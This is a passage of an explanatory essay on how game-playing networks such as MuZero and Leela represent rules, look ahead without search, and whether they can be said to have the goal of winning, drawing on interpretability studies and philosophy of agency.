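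The transformer in these tests received the full board before every move, so the results do not show whether *g* could track a game with three white queens. MuZero also had less need than this network to learn which moves are legal, because the rule program always supplies them at the root.

### Rules written as code

Some recent systems avoid having to read a hidden state by writing the model of the game as an ordinary program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game's rules and the records of five games, and asked it to write the game as a Python program. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar program with separate functions for the next position, the legal moves, the player to move and the payoffs at the end,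 a separation that MuZero lacks.

Lehrach and colleagues' system automatically tests the program against the recorded games and returns any errors to the language model, which revises the code. A tree search then uses the finished program to choose moves. The system produced correct programs for all five games without hidden information, including a simplified form of chess that the researchers invented so that the language model could not have seen its code. The search played about as well with these programs as with the true rules. The method failed on the card game gin rummy, where the program predicted fewer than 80% of new transitions correctly.

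People can read such a program, and a computer can check it completely if the game is small. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) compared a generated program for tic-tac-toe with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a search.

But these systems do not learn the rules from play alone. When Aguilar Martín withheld the written rules and supplied only recorded games, every attempt at two less familiar games, including the simplified chess, failed. Two of five attempts at an enlarged tic-tac-toe succeeded, apparently because the language model had already learned the game. The language models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, translated rules into code but did not infer missing ones, even from examples chosen to reveal them. MuZero learns from much less explicit information, though it needs millions of games.

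Aguilar Martín also shows that a nearly perfect model can be bad for planning. He added a tie-break to the simplified chess, under which the side with more pieces wins if both generals (the equivalent of kings) survive for 100 moves. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. In a test set of 40 random games, there is about a 36% chance that the rule never decides a game, in which case a program without it gets a perfect score. Such a program was right about more than 98% of the positions that its search visited. A hand-written version without the rule scored only 40% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them.

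Accuracy about the board is therefore a poor measure of a model's usefulness, whether the model is a program or a hidden state. A board decoded from MuZero's hidden state could be almost perfect but lack the one detail that decides the game, or it could have errors that don't affect play. MuZero would probably learn this tie-break, because it trains on its own games and the rule would decide many of them. It would be more likely to miss a rule that matters only in positions strong players avoid. A reader could discover that a rule was missing from a program by reading the code, but in MuZero the omission would show up only as wrong values in the positions where the rule applies.

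## Does a chess network look ahead without search?

A network can represent the whole board internally without looking ahead. In the earlier puzzle, it could play knight to g6 only because such sacrifices often win, without working out that a pawn must take the knight and that a rook then gives checkmate on h4.

MuZero's search relies on a policy and a value from a network. If that network already looks ahead, some of the planning happens before the search begins. The evidence comes from studies of the AlphaZero and Leela networks with search switched off.

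### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to find which human chess concepts the network represents and when they appear in training. They took some concepts, such as mobility and king safety, from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation and wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a separate probe on each of the network's 20 blocks at many points in a million-step training run. The positions came from human games, which AlphaZero had not been trained on.

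Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or from an untrained network, so the successful probes reflect something the network learned. For many concepts the probes stayed inaccurate until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's value output from a few concepts. Material and space (control of territory) began to contribute after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility contributed little before about 32,000. Until about 25,000 steps, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over the possible first moves, but by 60,000 it concentrated on standard ones. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who took part in the study, compared games between versions from different stages of training. In his view, the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely. It lost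 all 100 games to the version at 32,000. Later versions differed more in how well they judged attacks on the king.

Most of these concepts describe the board as it stands, so a network could represent all of them without looking ahead. Two results suggest a little look-ahead. First, a probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move became more accurate all the way through the network. Second, a probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score was far too favourable to White in 12 positions, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen in an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network therefore had to learn a minimal form of look-ahead.

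That look-ahead is very short, and a probe cannot show that the network uses it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later found new concepts involving sequences of moves and taught them to four grandmasters, as described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. But they took those sequences from AlphaZero's search, so their work does not show what the network does alone.

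### The third move in Leela's policy network

Jenner and colleagues needed positions that a network could not easily solve by pattern recognition. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept only those where a small Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of 10% or less and the full network gave each of them at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

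The altered boards for activation patching were chosen in a similar way. Each has one small change that sharply lowers the full network's rating of the winning move but barely changes the small network's. Shallow pattern matching should mostly miss such a change, so patching should pick out what the full network has learned beyond shallow patterns.

In the knight puzzle, the two boards differ only on h6. Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, layer by layer, and recorded how much the network's preference for knight to g6 fell. In an early layer, h6 had the largest effect, as expected. In the middle layers it was h4, which the rook reaches only on the third move. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands and where the policy output reads the first move. Information about the change therefore reached the third move's square before the first move's.

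The same sequence appeared on average over all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect in log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. They also looked at the 61 squares other than the altered one and those of the first and third moves. Patching whichever of these had the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%. Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no effect comparable to that of the third move's square.

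They then looked for the route by which information travels between the two squares. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each with 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 mattered far more than the other 359. In the knight puzzle, one of its weights controls how much information moves from h4 to g6. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so the effect is very specific. But it was large only in a minority of puzzles, and there are probably other routes.

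Some heads mostly connect squares that one kind of piece, such as a rook, could travel between. In puzzles longer than three moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached, which is hard to explain if the network only recognises that the first move looks promising.

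Finally, they trained a probe that takes the square of the first move and predicts where the third move will land. It was right in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Accuracy this high is possible only because the lines are nearly forced and Leela solves every puzzle in the set.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network on longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting the move about to be played as the first. A probe predicted the seventh move with low accuracy, only slightly better than a probe trained on a random network, so seven moves appears to be close to the network's limit.

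The effect depended heavily on the kind of line. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the third move goes to a different square, as in the knight puzzle. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head mattered much. The layer-12 head also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in the rest.

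Within one kind of line, however, the network appears to use the same mechanism at different distances. The layer-12 head responds to a sacrifice, a capture and a follow-up whether these are moves one to three or moves three to five. This would be unexpected if the network had learned a separate rule for each distance.

Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play at a time. A search also compares lines, so Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which two continuations were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of around one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This suggests that the network takes into account how both lines continue, although a tree search does far more than compare two short lines.

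Lin and colleagues found something similar in a newer Leela network, which seems to assess competing moves mostly in parallel, through separate features. For each of the two most likely moves, they identified the 100 internal features with the most influence. On average, only 7% of the combined set influenced both moves, and under 2% did in positions where the network strongly preferred one of them. One of their worked examples also shows the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

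### Look-ahead or elaborate pattern matching

Cruz concedes that these experiments cannot show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. It could have learned a template in which a piece lands next to the king, a pawn takes it, and a rook uses the line that has opened. Applying this template to a particular board would, like planning, make the rook's square important and require information to pass from there to the first move. The network's use of different heads for checkmates and other wins fits this explanation, since a general method of calculation should not need them.

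A chess network that can play at different levels provides a further, weak reason for doubt. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, which imitates human players of whatever rating it is given. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 made deeper layers more important for every type of move. This shift was larger for puzzle solutions than for the best other move in the same position, by 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If more skill meant looking further ahead, the difference might have been larger for longer mates. But the number of layers a network uses need not match how many moves ahead it looks, and a network that imitates people may solve puzzles differently from Leela.

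The piece-movement heads are harder to explain with templates. A template would have to include what the rook attacks from its new square, and to explain Cruz's result it would have to apply equally well two moves later. A template that did both would be working out consequences, even if only in certain kinds of position. Leela's network is probably best described as having learned short, specialised look-ahead, which it uses alongside ordinary pattern recognition. Testing it on positions unlike any in training, or under slightly changed rules, would show how general this ability is. Cruz proposes both tests as future work.

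### Right answers that the network overrides

A network that looks ahead may still not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, followed the policy through the same Leela network by switching off all the layers after a chosen one and letting the policy output read what was there. One of their examples is much like the knight puzzle with the colours reversed. Black plays knight to g3 with check, the h-pawn takes the knight, and rook to h6 is checkmate. The probabilities of three possible first moves change as follows (the layers run from 0 to 14):

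| Policy read after | Knight to g3 | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Layer 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| Layer 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| Layer 11 | 39% | 22% | 28% |
| Layer 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| Layer 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| Final output | 88% | 0% | 0% |

The queen move is a check that loses the queen. The rook move is the checkmate that ends the line, played two moves too early. The network may have found the last move of the line before the first, but the rook move also makes a threat of its own, so this one example proves little.

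In other puzzles, the right move ranks first in a middle layer but falls behind another move in later layers. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The right line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two. The right first move is usually forcing (a check in 76.9% of cases), and 87.3% of the lines involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network prefers a quiet move.

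Policies read from the middle layers play at only around 1,000 Elo and favor checks and captures, so they will sometimes pick a winning check by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Among the forgotten puzzles where patching had found look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13, cutting the single weight in the layer-12 head removed that move from first place in 29.9%. Look-ahead therefore produced some of the lost answers, though perhaps not all.

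In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still in first place after the last attention step, so most of the overriding happens at the end of the network. To find out why, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's evaluation to measure how each layer's preferred moves would change the position. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

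They then changed the internal numbers after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. They derived this change from ordinary positions, not from puzzles, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the network had already found the answer in each case, because in a general set of 10,000 puzzles the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles tend to reward bold play, so a bolder network will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. The change also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

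Lin and colleagues describe an even plainer failure in the newer network. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gives a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the original low probability to features concerned with defence.

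The training target does not cause this overriding. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the policy would have learned to play the winning move if these positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and a caution that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it is wrong. In general the last layer is very useful, raising the policy's strength from 1,670 Elo when read after layer 13 to 2,268 for the complete network.

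In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move its policy preferred. The value output had an advantage because each move had already been made on the board, whereas the policy has to choose from the original position in one pass. A program that tried both moves and compared the values would nearly always have chosen correctly.

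Such a network can therefore find the right move without playing it. Its policy combines the results of look-ahead with general preferences about good play, and these preferences can outweigh those results. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that look-ahead decides the move just because they find it inside a network, or that the network failed to find a checkmate just because it didn't play it. The overridden checkmates also raise the question of whether winning has any special status inside the network.

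### What carries over to MuZero

The results show that training a chess network to match the outcome of a search can teach it to look ahead without search. MuZero's policy is also trained to match a search, so the parts that evaluate a real board, *h* and *f*, may have learned to look ahead too. Some look-ahead may therefore remain when MuZero plays from its policy alone, as in the experiments where Hamrick and colleagues switched off its search after training. Those experiments measured what the search adds to any look-ahead already in the network.

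Differences in training limit the comparison with MuZero. The Leela network in the study learned from the searches of an earlier Leela network. Those searches used the true rules, so the training targets reflected what really follows each move. MuZero's targets come from searches in its own learned model, which may be least reliable for surprising moves such as sacrifices. The evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes mostly from such moves.

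Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, keeping only 2.5% of a set that already consisted of tactical positions. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and nobody has measured how often it does in an ordinary game.

The networks also differ in how they move information between squares. An attention head can carry it from h4 to g6 in one step, whereas MuZero's layers pass it only between neighbouring squares. MuZero has enough layers to carry information across the whole board, so it could still learn look-ahead, but it has no single weight between two squares that a researcher could cut. Researchers could instead train a probe to predict the third move from the hidden state that *h* returns for the real board, before the dynamics function has simulated any moves. If the probe succeeded, part of what looks like planning in the learned model would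 already have happened in *h*.

Overridden answers could do more harm in MuZero than in Leela. With enough simulations, Leela's search recovers many of the forgotten puzzles, because the rule program supplies the real position after the neglected move and the value output then rates it highly. MuZero's search evaluates only a predicted hidden state, so the policy's bias toward safe moves and the model's errors could together make the search miss a winning sacrifice that the network had already found.

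## What it would take for a chess program to have a goal

Leela's network can find a checkmate and still prefer a safer move. It may be trying to win but misjudging the position, or it may never have been trying to win. Which description is right depends on what a goal is, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

The disagreement is easiest to see by comparing three programs. The first is a table that lists the best move for every possible position, meaning the one that wins fastest where a win can be forced. A table for the whole game would be far too large to build, but programmers have built complete ones for endings with few pieces. The second is a conventional engine, with a search, a rule program and a hand-written test for checkmate. The third is MuZero.

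### Goals as a way of predicting moves

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the computer's electrical states using the laws of physics. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions, assuming that every part works. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the computer has information about the position and aims at checkmate, then works out the most rational move given that information and aim.

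Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for anyone, including their designers, to predict from the physics or the program. An opponent's best hope was to assume that the computer had a goal and predict its moves from that. Dennett's definition requires only that this assumption work. He considers doubts about whether the computer really has desires misplaced, because an opponent who spoke of "goal-specifications" instead would make the same predictions.

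Critics object that this makes it too easy to count as having a goal. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* quotes Stephen Stich's gloss that any object qualifies if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett sometimes extends the stance even to a thermostat, according to the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark*. If even a thermostat counts as wanting the room to be warm, saying that MuZero wants to win means little.

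Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that goals are patterns in behaviour, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits, and if the dots are random, there is no shorter way. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, sending the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits.

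The same measure applies to chess. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only 90% of the legal moves. If a program has 30 legal moves and we have no idea which one it will play, recording its choice takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. If assuming that it wants to win leaves three candidates, and it plays one of them, recording the choice takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Over 40 such moves, the assumption saves about 130 bits. Assuming a goal saves much less for a thermostat, because a full description of its switch is already short.

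Dennett's most extreme example is a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. One simple rule determines every change, so an observer could predict everything without mentioning chess, but only by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognised the chess player could work out its likely move in their head. Dennett adds that the pattern this observer recognises needs no matching structure inside the machine, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. He also accepts that two observers could attribute different goals to the same system and predict it equally well, with no deeper fact making one of them right.

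By this standard MuZero clearly has the goal of winning, but we can't infer anything about its network from that. Dennett himself wrote that successful predictions of this kind cannot confirm any particular account of a system's design. He compares explanations that rely on goals to a loan of intelligence, which the theorist has to repay by finding the mechanism behind the behavior.

He suggests a way to tell a goal from a fixed routine. A mouse might learn to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If someone then moves the bar back an inch, a mouse that only has a routine will still stop after four steps and miss it, but a mouse seeking food will take a fifth. In chess, one could test this by changing a familiar position so that the usual winning move fails and a different one wins.

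### Goals as a product of learning

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system has a goal depends on its history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts that did so, but it does not pursue a goal. For Butlin, a goal requires a more specific history, in which the system came to produce its outputs because of what they lead to.

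He contrasts AlexNet, an image classifier, with a network that learns to play Atari games by trial and error. AlexNet learned to label pictures by comparing each answer with the correct label. Its answers never affected which picture came next, so it could not learn to choose an answer that would lead to a better opportunity later. The Atari network can learn to take an action that earns no points itself but leads to a screen where points are available, because the learning algorithm gives the earlier action credit for those points.

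Butlin's definition of an agent has two conditions:

- At least some of the system's responses vary with the input, and a process that involves learning has shaped how they vary.
- Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences that process, which works to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

For Butlin, all agents in this sense, and only they, have goals. MuZero meets both conditions. The knight move to g6 earns no reward, but training adjusts the value of the position before it towards the result of the game. This is similar to Monte Carlo control, which rates each action by the average total reward that followed it, and which Butlin considers sufficient for agency. MuZero also plans with a model it has learned, which he accepts as another route to agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and suggests that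 learners that search ahead in a model may act for reasons. The program keeps its goal after training stops, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning.

A conventional engine does not qualify as having a goal, because it uses a model that a programmer supplied, and Butlin holds that planning without learning is not enough. AlphaZero is also given the rules, but it does learn. A network that learned from examples to copy a better player does not qualify either, even if it copies perfectly, so the transformer that learned to predict Stockfish's moves would have no goal. The Leela network in the look-ahead studies is harder to classify. It learned from an earlier network's searches, so its own moves did not affect its training data, which makes it seem more like a copy.

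This emphasis on history is odd, since a program's past affects its next move only through its present settings. If a random process produced a file with the same numbers as MuZero's network, the resulting program would play identically but, on this account, have no goal. Butlin accepts the equivalent conclusion about a perfect copy of a human that forms by chance. He argues that theories based on what happens at the moment of choice have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari program, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This defence is weaker for MuZero, because it searches before it moves.

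Butlin also says he is not trying to define what it is to have a goal in mind, or to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. Those questions are closer to what people want to know about MuZero's network.

### Goals as inner descriptions

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats goals as internal representations that control behaviour and combine with knowledge about the world. Psychologists test for goals by changing what is worth having, for example by moving the water in a maze. A rat that then stops going to the old location after very little training shows evidence of a goal, while one that keeps going there may have only a habit.

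Combining goals also differs from combining the behaviours that serve them. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue piece off to one side, so it makes a detour. In another situation, the small piece is pink and on the other side, so the rat detours that way. The average of the two paths may lead straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan a new path. Similarly, averaging a policy for winning at chess with a policy for promoting a pawn would not produce a good policy for winning by promotion.

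For this reason, MuZero's value estimate does not obviously represent a goal. Abel and Ho describe rewards as the basic elements of a goal, and value as the result of adding them up over time and across possible outcomes. A value therefore combines the goal with facts about the game. A separate description of the goal could be, for example, a score for each outcome, a logical condition on the position, or a short program that calculates the reward. A condition on a single position is enough for checkmate, but a draw by repetition needs a condition on the sequence of positions.

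Abel and Ho take the meaning of a goal to be a preference among ways of behaving, so different numbers can express the same goal. Scoring a win, a draw and a loss as 1, ½ and 0 expresses the same preferences as MuZero's +1, 0 and −1, because a draw is still halfway between a win and a loss. Football's 3, 1 and 0 expresses different preferences, because an even chance of winning or losing is then worth 1.5 points on average, and a player should prefer it to a certain draw worth 1. A number inside MuZero therefore has no meaning by itself. Doubling every value would not change its moves, because the search rescales the values before comparing them.

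Different rewards can also lead to the same best play. Abel and Ho describe a result about extra rewards that a designer adds to encourage progress. The best behaviour stays the same if each extra reward equals the change in some score from one state to the next. In chess, the score could be a player's lead in material, which starts at 0 and is counted as 0 once the game is over. Winning a queen then earns 9 extra points, but a player who still has that lead at the end loses those 9 points. The extra rewards add up to zero in every game, so nobody could tell from a perfect player's moves whether it had learned from them or only from the result.

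Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, separates representing a rule from executing it. He starts from Dennett's anecdote about a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although that rule was not written anywhere in the program. Cummins suggests several explanations. The program might consider the least valuable pieces first and reject most early moves as too timid, until only the queen is left. Or good opponents could respond to its opening in ways that force the queen out, in which case the early queen move is the opponent's goal rather than the program's.

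For Cummins, a program represents something only if it can use that thing as a premise in its reasoning. Even a program with an explicit instruction to bring the queen out would only be executing it, as a rubber band stretches when pulled. By this standard, the checkmate test in a conventional engine is a borderline case. The test describes the outcome exactly, the search depends on it, and a programmer can replace it, but the engine runs the test and cannot reason about it. The engine does represent that a particular line ends in checkmate.

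MuZero's network may have no separate part of this kind. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that an agent's goal and its way of dividing the world into states develop together. Someone walking to a park can treat all routes as equivalent, but if they also want coffee, they must distinguish the routes that pass a café. MuZero's hidden states come from training on values and policies, so they may already group positions by what matters for winning, as the merged state did in the four-state game. The goal would then shape the whole representation, and researchers could not simply replace that goal with another.

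### The sceptical view

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goals objectively. On this view, a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

They first criticise behavioural measures, which rate a system by how well the assumption that it maximises some score predicts its choices. The researcher has to choose the score in advance, and many scores fit the same behaviour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. These measures also fail when no choice makes a difference, as in chess when every move loses, because random behaviour then looks the same as purposeful behaviour.

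Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking inside a system for its goal, because the same goal can take different forms in different networks, and part of it may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse searching for cheese might be aware only of looking for something yellow.

Researchers tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about MuZero, because comparing the raw weights of many networks is much harder than probing the activity of one, as the chess studies do. The small networks also only sorted points into classes, so Butlin would say that they had no goals.

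The conceptual objections are more serious, although chess avoids some of them because its rules define a win exactly. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using goal measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study how purposeful behaviour emerges in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence.

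### The three programs compared

| Account | Table of perfect moves | Conventional engine | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (Dennett) | Goal | Goal | Goal |
| Learning history (Butlin) | No goal | No goal | Goal |
| Inner description (Abel and Ho; Cummins) | No goal | Borderline | Unknown |
| Sceptical (Rajcic and Søgaard) | Depends on the observer's model | Depends on the observer's model | Depends on the observer's model |

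The table of moves is an awkward case for Dennett, because "It plays the quickest win" is a far shorter description than the table itself, so his test gives it a goal. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends the opposing view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. Block's argument requires only that such a machine be logically possible, as he says in a passage quoted in *The Mind as Computer*, so the objection that nobody could build so large a table doesn't answer it. Dennett himself seems to see some merit in Block's view, since he points out that a man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he cannot read does not possess its information in the sense that matters for a chess computer.

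Butlin instead rejects the table because it has learned nothing. Winning could still explain every entry, since a programmer could fill in the table by working backwards from every checkmate. The table also contains no description of checkmate, and someone would have to work out the entries again if the object of the game changed.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the results of its possible actions. The engine does this with exact rules and MuZero does it with a learned substitute, but the table does not, because it only retrieves an answer.

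The accounts disagree most about the conventional engine. It contains a clearer description of winning than the other two programs do, but on Butlin's account it has no goal, because a programmer wrote that description and the engine learned nothing from playing.

### What an experiment could decide

Some of these disagreements cannot be settled by experiment. Dennett and Butlin could agree on every move a conventional engine makes and every line of its code, and still disagree about whether it has a goal. Similarly, no test on the programs themselves could distinguish MuZero from an identical network that arose by chance.

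An experiment could, however, compare particular goals, such as winning and gaining material. Each hypothesis about MuZero's goal would assign a probability to every move, and the test would use positions where the best move for winning differs from the best move for gaining material. If the winning hypothesis gives each of MuZero's actual choices a probability of 0.8 and the material hypothesis gives each 0.3, then recording 100 choices takes about 32 bits under the first and 174 under the second. This makes Dennett's idea of a shorter description measurable. It also partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about how finely to define a goal, because positions with both a quick and a slow win could show whether MuZero prefers to win quickly. The test could not distinguish goals that lead to the same moves in every position, such as winning with and without extra rewards for material that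 cancel out.

The test with the rat needs more care, because MuZero has no input that could indicate a change in the rules. If the first player to promote a pawn now wins, and MuZero still pursues checkmate, this does not show that it has only a habit. A person who had not been told of the change would do the same. A fairer test would freeze the representation and dynamics functions and retrain only the prediction function under the new rule. If MuZero then learned the new game much faster than an untrained network, much of its knowledge of chess would be independent of the old goal.

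This would still not show that MuZero represents a goal. To show that, researchers would have to find internal numbers that stand for the outcome, replace them with numbers for another outcome, and see whether MuZero began to plan for the new one without retraining. MuZero would have to find quiet preparatory moves in unfamiliar positions, because an edit could make it more likely to promote a pawn without any planning.

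Success would be evidence against Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that researchers cannot find goals by probing a network, although Rajcic and Søgaard could still say that calling those numbers a goal is the observer's choice. Failure would be harder to interpret because the goal might be spread throughout the hidden states, as one would expect from Amir and colleagues' theory.

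## Does the network represent winning?

DeepMind's programmers built the goal of winning into MuZero in two places, by defining the score for each finished training game and by making the search favor high values. The network's value output learns to predict that score and supplies the values that the search uses.

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the value output as a prediction, for example of the winner. Such a prediction doesn't have to include a preference for winning, and a gambler could use it to place bets. The search formula makes the program favour moves with high values, and a programmer could reverse this by changing a sign in the formula, without changing the network.

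The policy, however, does learn that preference, because it is trained to imitate the search. If a programmer changed the sign in the search, the value would still be a good forecast of the result of normal play, but the policy would also still assign high probability to good moves.

Training does not require either output to recognise checkmate. The network has no output for the end of the game, and chess training omits the reward error that could have taught the dynamics function to mark the winning move. The value target does not mark checkmate either, because every position in a game has the same target, except that the sign changes between the players. Checkmate stands out only across many games, because the side that gives it always wins, while other good positions sometimes lead to a draw or a loss.

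Strictly, the value is an expected score, not the probability of winning. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that AlphaZero and early versions of Leela counted a draw as half a win. MuZero does the same. A value of 0 can therefore mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning or losing.

Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. In one example, they give 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss, which MuZero would have to express as the single number 0.114. In one drawn game from a computer championship, Stockfish rated the position as exactly equal from move 22, while Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50. In another drawn game from the same championship, Leela predicted a draw from early on. MuZero's value output cannot distinguish such cases, although its hidden state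 could.

### Signs of checkmate in Leela's network

A network could still learn to represent checkmate because doing so helps with prediction. Lin and colleagues looked for interpretable features in a recent Leela network and found some that seem related to winning. In the last layer, one feature tends to be active across the whole board when the predicted value is above 0.8, and another when it is below −0.8. These features respond to the overall forecast and do not represent how a game is won.

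Other features relate more directly to checkmate. One marks squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate on the next move. It is right 67% of the time when active, but it is active for only 10% of such threats, so the network would need other features to represent them reliably. Lin and colleagues interpret another feature as marking squares where the player's own queen or rook could give checkmate, but the rule they used to verify this tested only for check.

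They also changed the network's internal numbers in the position where it gives a mate in one a probability of only 28.8%. White's queen can take a pawn on h7 with mate, because a white bishop protects the queen and Black's rook does not defend h7. When they strongly suppressed the features that carry the bishop's control of h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. When they made the network treat h7 as defended by the rook, the probability fell to 9.3%. The network therefore uses the facts that make this move checkmate. But whether any queen capture is safe depends on the same kinds of facts, so the result does not show that the network distinguishes checkmate from a strong attack.

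Another of their examples suggests that the network may not make this distinction cleanly. While choosing a checkmating move, the network also took into account whether the move would stop the opponent's own threat of mate. That threat is irrelevant because the opponent never gets another turn. A network that treated checkmate as the end of the game would not need this information, although it might compute it anyway before identifying the mate.

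Leela's search takes the result of a finished game from the rule program, so its network never has to evaluate a checkmate that is already on the board. MuZero's network has to evaluate such positions, so it is more likely to represent checkmate.

### After the game is over

MuZero's search can continue past checkmate, and training treats final positions as unchanging, which is meant to keep the predicted value the same. The most direct evidence of how the network handles a finished game is whether that value stays the same in practice.

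Guei and colleagues tested this in Gomoku. They took 500 late training games and ran the dynamics function through each one from the empty board to the winning move, without giving it any real board after the first. They then applied 100 further moves and compared the predicted values with the true result. The values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. The training unroll covers only five moves, of which at most about four can follow a win, so the model generalized to more than twice as many moves past a win as it was trained on.

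These positions are common enough to matter. Their share of the search tree rises as the game nears its end and as the search grows, because fewer sensible moves remain to explore. In one tree, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black.

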